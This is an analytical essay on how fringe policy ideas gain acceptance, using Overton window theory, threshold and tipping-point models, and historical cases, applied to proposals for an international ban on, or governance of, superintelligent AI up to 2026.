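# Why global governance of superintelligence has been slow to gain acceptance, and what would change expert and public attention

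## What do "Overton window" and "planetary-scale governance" mean here?

The Overton window is the range of policies that a politician can back at a given time without seeming too extreme to hold office. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, which no existing system does. Proposals to govern it on a world scale include a treaty ban, an international inspectorate and a single project under several governments. For a long time such proposals stayed at the edge of politics. By September 2026 lawmakers in Britain, Canada and the United States were openly backing a ban, but no binding international limit existed. Whether acceptance has been slow depends on what counts as acceptance and whose acceptance is meant.

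### Overton's window

Joseph Overton (1960–2003) was an engineer who became senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Midland, Michigan. In the mid-1990s, donors wanted to know why they should give money to an organisation with no vote in any legislature rather than to a candidate. He answered that politicians can choose only from a narrow range of options, which he called the window of political possibilities, and that a think tank can change that range. Joseph Lehman, the Center's president, told this story in the On the Media radio segment *How Fringe Ideas Become Policy*. He added that colleagues named the idea after Overton only once he had died.

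The Center's earliest account for general readers is an essay by Russell (2006), a graduate student and former intern there. He asked readers to picture a yardstick standing on end, with the most extreme policies on an issue at the two ends and every gradation in between. Only the policies within one stretch of it, the window, are politically possible at any time. Overton labelled the ends "more freedom" and "less freedom", meaning less or more government interference. The reasoning comes from public choice economics, which treats politicians as self-interested like everyone else. Officeholders risk losing the next election if they stray too far from what constituents think, so they stay inside the window even when a policy outside it would be better.

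Overton's usual example was Michigan's schools. In the 1980s a politician there could propose small changes to home schooling, but proposing charter schools (independent schools with public funding) was politically unacceptable. According to Russell, as citizens learned of alternatives that worked elsewhere, the upper edge of the window rose until candidates could campaign for charter schools without losing. The lower edge rose too, and it became unwise to propose new restrictions on home schooling. An idea can also drop out of the window. The Mackinac Center's example is Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. It was federal law a few generations ago, but virtually no politician would endorse it now.

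The Mackinac Center holds that politicians seldom move the Overton window, and instead follow as families, media, churches, social movements and think tanks change what people regard as normal. This change can be slow. The Center's *What is the Overton Window* (2025) traces American drink-driving law back to 1980, when Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving after a driver killed her daughter. It took decades of lobbying to get tough penalties in all fifty states.

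This model began as a pitch to donors, and the Michigan story is the Center's account of its own success. Laura Marsh, a New Republic writer who spoke in the same radio segment, thought it absurd to credit Overton alone when others in the state were pushing in the same direction. The Center also concedes that false beliefs can shift the window as easily as true ones, and cites the belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. So a shift in the window towards a ban on superintelligence doesn't prove that the ban is a good idea.

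Many commentators now use "Overton window" differently from Overton, to mean a tactic in which an activist demands something outrageous so that a merely bold demand looks moderate. Lehman rejects that reading and says the window is a model of how ideas and policies change. A later Mackinac Center post mentions technology commentators who worry that the window keeps them from raising concerns about AI.

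### Treviño's six degrees

In 2006 the political commentator Joshua Treviño divided the spectrum into six degrees of acceptance: unthinkable, radical, acceptable, sensible, popular and policy. Mises Wire, a libertarian publication, defines "unthinkable" as too radical for public discussion and "radical" as outside mainstream debate but still discussed among activists. The window begins at "acceptable".

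The Overton window is a descriptive scale that nobody has turned into a measurement. Slow Boring's newsletter essay *The myth of the Overton Window* places same-sex marriage on the border between radical and unthinkable in 1991, and at acceptable or perhaps sensible by 2003. Those are reasonable judgements, but another observer could move either by a step, and no data would settle the disagreement. An idea also doesn't have to move through the steps in order, since a proposal can do well in polls while most legislators still think it foolish.

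A fair guess is that a ban on superintelligence is "acceptable" in Britain's Overton window. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill by the MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. "Radical" seems too low for an idea with that many legislators on record supporting it, but the refusal suggests that the people who would have to enact a ban don't consider it "sensible".

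### What counts as superintelligence

Published definitions of superintelligence all describe AI that outperforms humans, but they differ on how many tasks it must do better, and a ban worded with "most" would apply earlier than one worded with "all". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, define it as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition for a ban, uses "essentially all" tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, omit "nearly" in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They also distinguish superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans across all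 cognitive domains and would probably come first. An American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, sets a lower bar. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, it would cover AI that exceeds human performance across most tasks or is able to plan humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

Campaigners sometimes define superintelligence by its danger instead. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, addressed to Canadian politicians, defines superintelligent AI as systems that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability. This definition makes a ban easy to support, because few people want a machine that can escape human control. But a developer who believes that its own system would stay obedient could argue that the ban doesn't cover it.

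Inspectors cannot apply any of these definitions before the system exists, so detailed proposals rely on substitutes, mainly the amount of computation used in training.

The term "superintelligence" became more ambiguous on 22 September 2026, when President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the US government would call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in official communications. An American official who praises "super intelligence" may now mean an ordinary chatbot. The Straits Times' *Trump renames AI ‘super intelligence’ as leaders jostle over dangers* grouped the change with other such renamings, including the "Gulf of America".

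### Why the scale has to be planetary

Planetary-scale governance means rules or institutions for superintelligence that would have to bind all states able to build it, because its effects would reach everyone. Miotti, who works at ControlAI and is arguing for its cause, holds in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every nation, because borders can't stop a system that can overpower governments. The argument for governance at this scale also rests on competition. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but no one else did, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years.

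Des Browne, a former British Defence Secretary, accepts both claims in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. He wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home, then gather a coalition for a worldwide ban. He thinks agreement is possible in principle because no state gains from a technology that nobody can control.

Binding every capable state is a narrower aim than world government. In MIRI's draft, the United States and China begin as the only members of an executive council. Other countries join for security and access to AI infrastructure, and those that refuse face sanctions. But binding every capable state is still more than most politicians mean by "global". Burnham promised the UN that Britain would work towards a single set of global principles and standards, which would meet this definition only if somebody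 could enforce them. More than 20 mostly European governments asked for binding safety measures that month, but China and the United States did not endorse the idea, and no limit would work without them.

The premises are open to dispute. Anyone who expects AI's harms to resemble those of earlier software can leave them to national law, and OpenAI took roughly that view of existing systems in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). In the same post, OpenAI warned that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, which might fail anyway. Trump objects to global governance as such, and told the UN that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

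Overton's model fits this problem imperfectly because it covers one electorate and the politicians who answer to it. A rule for superintelligence would have to fall inside the window in Washington and also be acceptable in Beijing, where leaders do not depend on winning a competitive election.

### Four kinds of proposal

**Prohibition.** The Future of Life Institute's petition, with 71,390 signatures on its page, calls for a ban that would last until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Such a ban is a moratorium, an agreed halt until stated conditions are met. A draft by Scher and colleagues of what a halt might involve would prohibit training any AI system with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. These limits would restrict developers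 immediately, because training DeepSeek-R1, an existing Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

The plan relies on hardware for verification, which means checking that each party is keeping the agreement. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive specialised chips, so member states would locate existing chips, track new ones and forbid any cluster larger than 16 high-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. The draft would also ban some research, because better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, training that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years, close to the threshold where monitoring begins. MIRI's team admits that its plan would forgo benefits, give up the American lead and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, but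 it judges the race more dangerous.

People who favour a ban on superintelligence can still disagree about much of what AI companies should be allowed to do in the near term. ControlAI asks Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit superintelligent AI. Miotti wants other AI development to continue for defence and competitiveness, whereas MIRI would halt general AI progress well short of superintelligence, before AI can automate AI research.

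**An inspection agency.** In a May 2023 OpenAI post, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. An international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then make it law. Development would continue under supervision. Scher and colleagues object that nobody, including international standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. If they are right, inspectors would have no reliable safety test to apply.

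The same OpenAI post suggested that major governments could set up **a joint project** that many current efforts would join. A merged effort would have nobody to race against. OpenAI gave the idea half a sentence and offered an alternative, a collective cap on how fast frontier capability may grow each year. President Macron also called at the UN for pooled investment, in an open-source model, but he wants independence from the great powers, so his project would add a competitor.

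**Arrangements for a world that already has superintelligence.** The question here is who makes decisions once superintelligence exists, and by what right. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's early concept of a "singleton" refers to a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, so the term doesn't imply approval. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could compress a century of technological change into a decade or less. They want institutions to prepare for problems such as extreme concentrations of power, the moral status of digital minds and claims to resources in space.

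These arrangements have had the least attention. Scher and colleagues list five main strategies under discussion: licensing by governments, early help for defenders, a joint project, racing ahead while slowing opponents, and preventing superintelligence until the world is ready. All five concern the period leading up to superintelligence. The agreement they propose would lapse once conditions are safe enough, perhaps with a globally monitored project in place, and it leaves open the politics of the world after that. OpenAI wrote that people everywhere should decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, but admitted that it did not know how to design a mechanism for that. Scher and colleagues advocate a halt, and their list is not a full survey of the field, but the petition and ControlAI's statement also leave out these later arrangements.

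### Whose acceptance, and of what kind

Overton had voters and legislators in mind. Because superintelligence is a technical subject, AI researchers and policy experts matter too. Others rely on researchers' judgment of the danger, and policy experts judge whether a treaty could work. Researchers' views appear in surveys and papers, policy experts' in draft agreements and critiques, the public's in polls, and officials' in speeches and votes. Some evidence combines these groups. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the petition's first signatories the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Steve Bannon. Because the signatories come from several groups, the number of signatures does not measure the opinion of any one of them.

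Treviño's single ladder also combines different kinds of acceptance. An idea is sayable when people with a position to lose can support it under their own names. It is seriously studied when specialists work out how it would operate and critics respond to the details. It is enacted only when a binding rule is in force, so voluntary pledges and bills still before a legislature do not count.

By September 2026 some officials could openly support a ban, as Liberal, Conservative and Bloc Québécois members of Canada's parliament had done by signing ControlAI's statement. Serious study of a ban had at least begun, and MIRI's draft agreement appeared in the proceedings of a 2026 academic conference. But one detailed draft by committed advocates is little evidence that policy experts in general had taken up the idea, and MIRI itself wrote that the political will to enact the agreement did not exist.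 Philosophers had been writing about arrangements for a world after superintelligence for two decades, but hardly any politicians had raised them.

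## How does a fringe policy idea become acceptable?

In Overton's model, politicians follow public opinion. The model doesn't explain in detail how opinion moves, or why a legislature acts on an acceptable idea in one year and not another. Political scientists, economists and sociologists have proposed more specific mechanisms for both. Several imply that a long period without visible change is weak evidence about what will happen next.

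### Why governments act when they do

In the late 1970s, the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in Washington about health and transport policy. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he concluded that three processes, which he called streams, run largely independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something government should fix because an indicator worsens, a disaster occurs or an existing programme visibly fails. In the policy stream, specialists circulate proposals, often for years, and keep those that look workable, affordable and consistent with their colleagues' values. In the politics stream, elections, lobbying and the national mood change what leaders are willing to do.

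A policy window opens when a problem becomes pressing or the politics change. A proposal gets through if somebody attaches it to the problem while politicians are still interested. Kingdon called the people who do this "policy entrepreneurs", and observed that many had been promoting the same solution long before the problem appeared. Windows close quickly, because officials feel they have dealt with the matter or because the people who cared leave office. This gives advocates a reason to write detailed plans before politicians want them, as MIRI did with its draft agreement on superintelligence. But Kingdon's account is much easier to apply afterwards than in advance, because almost any reform that passed had a problem, a proposal and some willing politicians.

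In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones looked at longer periods and argued that most policies barely change for years because a small group of officials, legislators and interest groups controls the subject, protected by a favourable public image. American civil nuclear power was controlled this way in the 1950s. Critics break that control by changing the image and by taking the dispute to a new venue where the established group has less influence, such as a court, a state government or a different congressional committee. The new venue attracts attention, which brings in more critics, and policy then changes rapidly. In later work, Jones and Baumgartner found a similar pattern in federal budgets. Most yearly changes to a spending category were tiny and a few were enormous, with fewer moderate changes than a bell curve would predict.

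### Why public attention fades

Public concern can open a policy window, but it may not last long enough for a government to do anything expensive. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs explained why by describing an "issue-attention cycle" in American domestic politics. At first, experts are alarmed about a bad condition but the public isn't. Then dramatic events make the public alarmed, but also confident that society can solve the problem soon. People gradually learn that a solution would cost a great deal, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Some get discouraged, some avoid the subject because it frightens them, others get bored, and public attention moves to another issue.

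After public concern peaks, the issue still gets more attention on average than it did before, and agencies and programmes founded during the period of alarm usually survive. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which Congress set up for the War on Poverty and which still existed in 1972, when poverty was no longer a central public concern. The American government tends to create and reorganise agencies most when public concern is highest or just afterwards. So a campaign probably needs to win a permanent institution during the alarm, rather than only speeches, to have a lasting effect.

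According to Downs, the issues that go through this cycle usually harm a minority, benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and do not stay exciting. AI fits the pattern of benefits, since many people use it and a few companies profit greatly. It fits the pattern of harm less well, because a catastrophe from superintelligence would harm more than a minority, though nobody is suffering from one now. Downs offered the cycle as an observation and did not measure it.

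### When people hide what they think

Preference falsification means saying in public something other than what one believes, for fear of the social consequences. Kuran (1989) used the idea in *Sparks and prairie fires* to explain why revolutions surprise even people who had good reason to expect them.

In Kuran's model everyone has a private preference, *x*, which is the position they would take in a secret ballot, and a public preference, *y*, which is the position they declare. The value a person gets from a declaration is

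V(*y* | *x*) = R(*y*) + N(*y* | *x*).

R is reputation, the rewards and punishments a person gets from others, and it rises with the number who already back the same side. N is integrity, which falls as a person's declared position moves away from their private one. The formula leaves out the benefit of changing the government, because one person's declaration has almost no effect on whether the government changes. Someone who hates the regime may therefore keep praising it while the opposition looks small. When the opposition grows a little, those with the strongest private objections switch sides, which makes it safer for the next person to switch, and a threshold cascade can follow.

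Kuran documented how badly observers misjudged three revolutions. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the opposition from exile, told close associates that the Shah would survive. In early 1917, Lenin told a Swiss audience that older men like himself would not live to see Russia's revolution, which began that February. Kuran's later article, *Now out of Never* (1991), applied the theory to Eastern Europe in 1989 and predicted that political revolutions would continue to surprise the world.

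The theory of preference falsification fits dictatorships best, because people there can be severely punished for saying what they think. In a democracy, an anonymous poll is fairly close to a secret ballot, so large numbers of respondents are less likely to be hiding their views. Preference falsification is more plausible for a legislator or scientist who must sign a statement by name and might lose standing for it.

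### A riot of one hundred, or of one

Eleven years before Kuran, the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that a small difference can decide whether a cascade happens. His *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window unprompted. That brings in the person with threshold 1, those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and the process continues until all 100 have joined.

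If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and the other 99 stay the same, only one person riots, because everyone else is waiting to see at least two rioters. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter pointed out that newspapers would report the full riot as the work of a crowd of radicals and the other as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens, although the two crowds are almost identical.

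The general rule is short. Let F(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and let *r*(*t*) be the share who have joined by time *t*. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = F(*r*(*t*)),

and the process stops where F(*r*) = *r*, because nobody who is still waiting has seen enough others act. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As long as the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds spread, stays below about 12.2, no more than about six people riot. Just above that figure nearly everybody does, though the average hasn't changed.

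Opinion can therefore look fixed shortly before it changes. If one legislator out of a hundred backs a ban, observers can't tell whether the other 99 oppose it or would back it once a second legislator did. Polls seldom help, because pollsters usually ask people whether they support a policy, not how many others would have to support it first.

The same arithmetic should also discourage anyone counting on a cascade. Granovetter imagined drawing crowds of 100 at random from a city whose thresholds run evenly from 0% to 99%. About 37% of these crowds would contain no instigator, and about 14% would contain one instigator and nobody ready to follow. So about half the time, a population capable of a full riot would produce one rioter or none, purely because of who turned up. Who people know also matters. A man with a threshold of 50% stays out if he sees 48 rioters in a crowd of 100. But if 15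 of his 20 friends are among the rioters and he counts each friend twice, he sees a share of 52.5% and joins.

### A committed quarter

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested whether a persistent minority can overturn an established convention. They recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired members at random, showed both the same photograph of a face and asked each to type a name for it. Both players earned 10 cents if their names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. People working with the researchers then began to type a different name and never switched back.

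The outcome depended on the confederates' share of the group. In the five groups where they made up 21% or less, the old name survived, and on average only 6% of the ordinary players were using the new one at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, a majority of the ordinary players switched. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome.

Campaigners who quote the 25% figure as a target for public opinion are applying it well beyond what the experiment tested. Centola and colleagues wrote that they did not expect it to be universal. In the supplement to their paper, they simulated players who choose whichever name they have heard most often recently. The tipping point is 24.2% when players remember 12 interactions and 40% when they remember 100. If players like the new name twice as much as the old one, less than 10% is enough. Iacopini,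 Petri and colleagues (2021), in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, modelled people who interact in groups instead of pairs, and found that the necessary minority can be very small under some conditions. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) gives 20% to 30% as the typical range in Centola's line of research, and adds that it depends on how people are connected and how they think.

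Applying any of these numbers to politics is a larger problem. The players had no stake in which name won and earned money only by agreeing, and no rival group was committed to the old name. Voters lose nothing when a stranger holds a different view on AI, and a ban on superintelligence would have wealthy, persistent opponents. Ticking "support" in a poll also doesn't make someone as committed as the confederates, who never wavered. The experiment does establish that tipping points can occur among real people under controlled conditions. Earlier research had mostly inferred this from models and historical cases.

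### From one state to many

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink applied the idea of a tipping point to how governments adopt norms, or shared standards of proper behaviour, in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). Campaigners, whom they called norm entrepreneurs, first persuade a few states. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who saw the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in 1859, did this for the protection of the wounded and of medical staff in war. Once enough states accept the norm, others follow in a cascade, largely because their leaders want approval abroad and legitimacy at home. Eventually the norm becomes so ordinary that hardly anyone debates it.

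An international norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of states have adopted it. Twenty countries adopted women's suffrage between the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 and 1930, and about 48 more adopted it in the next twenty years. Every country that adopted it before 1930 was under strong pressure from its own suffrage movement, but many later adopters were not. About 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. Finnemore and Sikkink admitted that nobody had a theory of why norms tip when they do, and that many never reach a tipping point.

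They added that some states are critical, meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. Great powers are not always critical. The political scientist Petrova points out that the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions spread quickly although the United States, Russia and China opposed them, and she argues that great-power opposition can even help a norm start to spread. But a country that clears its own landmines protects its own people whatever the United States does. A limit on superintelligence cannot work without both the United States and China, so the number of signatories would be a poor guide to how close such a treaty was to working.

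### School choice

Overton's own cause, school choice, spent decades in what Kingdon would call the policy stream. In 1955 the economist Milton Friedman proposed that governments fund schooling through vouchers that parents could spend at private schools. The idea of charter schools had a separate origin. Ray Budde, an education professor, and Albert Shanker, who led a national teachers' union, made it widely known in 1988, and Minnesota passed the first charter law in 1991.

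Michigan's charter law fits Kingdon's account closely. In March 1993 the Kalkaska school district ended its school year months early after local voters refused a tax increase. That July the legislature abolished the property tax that paid for most school operations. It had not agreed on a replacement, so it had to redesign school funding by the end of the year. Governor John Engler wanted schools to compete, Minnesota had supplied a model, and the legislature passed the charter law in December. The Mackinac Center may have made the idea familiar, but it did not cause the funding crisis.

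Vouchers are much harder to reconcile with the Overton window. Gallup and the educators' association Phi Delta Kappa regularly asked Americans whether parents should be able to choose a private school at public expense. Support was 24% in 1993, 46% in 2002 and 29% in 2013. Voters rejected vouchers in California in 1993 and 2000, in Michigan in 2000 (by 69% to 31%) and in Utah in 2007.

Vouchers spread anyway, through courts and legislatures. In *Zelman v. Simmons-Harris* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that parents could use public vouchers at religious schools. Its decisions in *Espinoza* (2020) and *Carson* (2022) stopped states from excluding religious schools from such programmes. Arizona opened its scheme to every pupil in 2022, and more than a dozen states have adopted programmes on a similar scale. Yet in November 2024, voters in Kentucky, Nebraska and Colorado rejected school-choice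 measures. A defender of Overton could reply, probably rightly, that Republican legislators fear primary voters more than the general electorate. But that means a policy can become law even when most voters reject it when asked directly. Baumgartner and Jones's change of venue explains this case better than a change in public opinion does.

### Same-sex marriage

Two men in Minneapolis applied for a marriage licence in 1970, and in 1972 the US Supreme Court dismissed their appeal in a single sentence. In 1988 the General Social Survey, a long-running national study, found that about 11% of Americans thought same-sex couples should have the right to marry. The issue reached national politics through Hawaii's supreme court, which held in 1993 that refusing licences to same-sex couples was presumptively sex discrimination. Congress responded in 1996 with the Defense of Marriage Act, which denied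 federal recognition to same-sex marriages. Gallup began polling on the issue that year.

| Year | Support in Gallup's polls | Main event |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 27% | Congress passes the Defense of Marriage Act |
| 1999 | 35% | Vermont's supreme court orders equal benefits, which leads to civil unions |
| 2004 | 42% | Marriages begin in Massachusetts after a 2003 court ruling; 13 states adopt constitutional bans |
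| 2009 | 40% | Iowa's supreme court legalises same-sex marriage |
| 2011 | 53% | New York's legislature does the same |
| 2013 | 53% | *United States v. Windsor* strikes down the core of the 1996 act |
| 2015 | 60% | *Obergefell v. Hodges* legalises same-sex marriage in every state |
| 2023 | 71% | |

Polls show that support rose gradually in this case, though writers often cite it as a sudden reversal. Support rose by 33 points in the 19 years to 2015, or less than two points a year, and it stalled between 2004 and 2009. The rise came from younger people replacing older ones and from many individuals changing their minds.

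Politicians moved much more abruptly. In March and April 2013, while the Supreme Court was considering two marriage cases, more than a dozen senators announced their support within about a month. This looks like the cascade Granovetter and Kuran described, with each announcement making the next one safer. Barack Obama's record also offers some evidence of preference falsification. He endorsed same-sex marriage on a questionnaire in 1996, opposed it as a presidential candidate in 2008, and endorsed it again in May 2012. His strategist David Axelrod wrote in a 2015 memoir that Obama had concealed his real view for political reasons, though Obama disputed this.

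Courts repeatedly acted on same-sex marriage before legislators would, and the Massachusetts court did so while most Americans were still opposed. The immediate result was a wave of state bans, so moving a decision to another institution can also provoke opponents. Gallup found that support among Republicans later fell, from 55% in 2021 and 2022 to 41% in 2025. Advocates of international limits on AI should be careful with this comparison, because one American state could marry same-sex couples without the agreement of the others, and the change required no sacrifice from most citizens.

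### The ideas that failed

People who write about the Overton window tend to pick causes that won. They trace a policy that is now law back to a time when respectable people laughed at it, and present the steps in between as a path. This makes being on the fringe look like an early stage of success. To know how often fringe ideas become accepted, one would have to follow all the ideas that were on the fringe at a given date, including those whose supporters campaigned for decades without success.

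Some proposals failed despite wide support. The Equal Rights Amendment, which would have written equality of the sexes into the US Constitution, passed Congress in March 1972, and 30 of the 38 states it needed ratified it within a year. On almost any theory of tipping points, 30 states out of 50 should have been enough, but only five more ratified it before the deadline expired in 1982. In 1968 about 80% of Americans told Gallup they wanted to replace the Electoral College with a direct popular vote for president, and the House of Representatives approved an amendment to do so by 338 votes to 70 in 1969. The Senate never voted on the amendment because opponents filibustered it.

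*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, included failed proposals as well as successful ones. It covered 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. When about 80% of the public favoured a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. The sample omits ideas too obscure for pollsters to ask about, so the success rate for fringe proposals is presumably much lower.

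Kuran explained that hindsight misleads here because, once a revolution has exposed hidden grievances, almost any writer can use them to make it look inevitable. His own theory is open to a related criticism, because he chose three revolutions that succeeded and surprised people, and no dictatorships that looked stable and stayed stable. Thresholds and private preferences are also hard to observe, so a believer in the theory can say after every failure that the moment had not yet come.

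World government is the failed idea that most resembles global governance of superintelligence. In 1949, 111 members of the US House, including John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford, co-sponsored a resolution to make developing the United Nations into a world federation a fundamental objective of American foreign policy. Within a few years the idea had almost disappeared from Congress. Only 67 House members voted against the Defense of Marriage Act in 1996, yet same-sex marriage later gained acceptance. The number of representatives willing to go on record was a poor guide to which cause would succeed.

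## How far has opinion on governing superintelligence moved, and when?

Before 2023 almost no politician had taken a public position on superintelligence. By December 2026 both houses of the US Congress had a bill to ban it, Britain's prime minister had made control of advanced AI the main goal of his year leading the G20, and the United States and China had agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. Opinion moved in two bursts, in 2023 and 2026, and governments retreated in between. No state has accepted a binding limit on building superintelligence.

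### Up to 2022: philosophers and forums

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, so it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He proposed no institution to ensure that it would be. For decades people discussed superintelligence mainly in essays, in science fiction, on mailing lists and, from 2009, on LessWrong, a forum started by Eliezer Yudkowsky. The institute he had co-founded in 2000, now MIRI, at first aimed to bring superintelligence about sooner.

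Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the danger of superintelligence to a much wider audience. That October, Elon Musk said at MIT that he was inclined to favour some regulatory oversight of AI, perhaps at the international level. Many AI researchers thought this absurd. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The Obama White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little impact on current policy. Britain's *National AI Strategy* (2021) promised to take the long-term risk from misaligned AGI seriously, but proposed no limit on building it.

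Even people who expected superintelligence to cause a catastrophe seldom called for a halt to AI development or regarded one as a respectable proposal. In December 2022 the researcher Katja Grace published *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay about her colleagues' reluctance to consider the idea. Many assumed that slowing AI was impossible, or that asking for it would make enemies of the developers they hoped to influence.

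### 2023: the danger becomes respectable

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause. Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and more than 30,000 others signed it, but no leading laboratory paused.

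Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. A week later, in TIME, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, including military ones, and wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The next day a reporter at a White House briefing quoted his prediction that everyone on Earth would die, and people in the room laughed.

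On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. The statement recommended no policy, which probably helps explain why people who disagreed about policy signed it. It made the danger easier to mention in public, but did little to build support for any particular remedy.

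Officials responded within months. In June the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said he favoured the idea of an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The British government chose Ian Hogarth to lead its new AI taskforce, although he had argued in the Financial Times that April for confining the most dangerous research to a single secure facility. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in her annual speech in September. On 1 and 2 November Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. They agreed to study the risks and meet again but set no limits.

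### 2024 and 2025: governments retreat

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill far milder than a ban, in August 2024. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write a safety plan and keep the ability to shut the model down, and they could have been sued if it caused a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, arguing that a model's size was a poor guide to its danger. Two months later a congressional commission on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

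On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers to report their largest training runs. The next international summit, in Paris that February, no longer had "safety" in its title. Vice-President JD Vance told the delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration, which contained no binding commitments, and days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

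The retreat was strongest in Washington, but uneven even there. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The European Union's AI Act had come into force in August 2024, with extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter safety law than the one he had vetoed exactly a year earlier.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, called for a prohibition with no end date, whereas the institute's 2023 letter had asked for a six-month pause. The heads of the leading AI companies had signed the earlier sentence about extinction but did not sign the new statement. Its first signatories still ranged from Hinton to Steve Bannon, so prominent people were now willing to endorse a drastic policy as well as a warning. The American government was moving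 the other way at the time, so official speeches did not reflect this shift in the Overton window.

### Summer 2026: people inside the industry ask to slow down

Earlier in 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had complained that politics was too slow for AI. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a full day to say hello. By September he also wanted AI itself to slow down.

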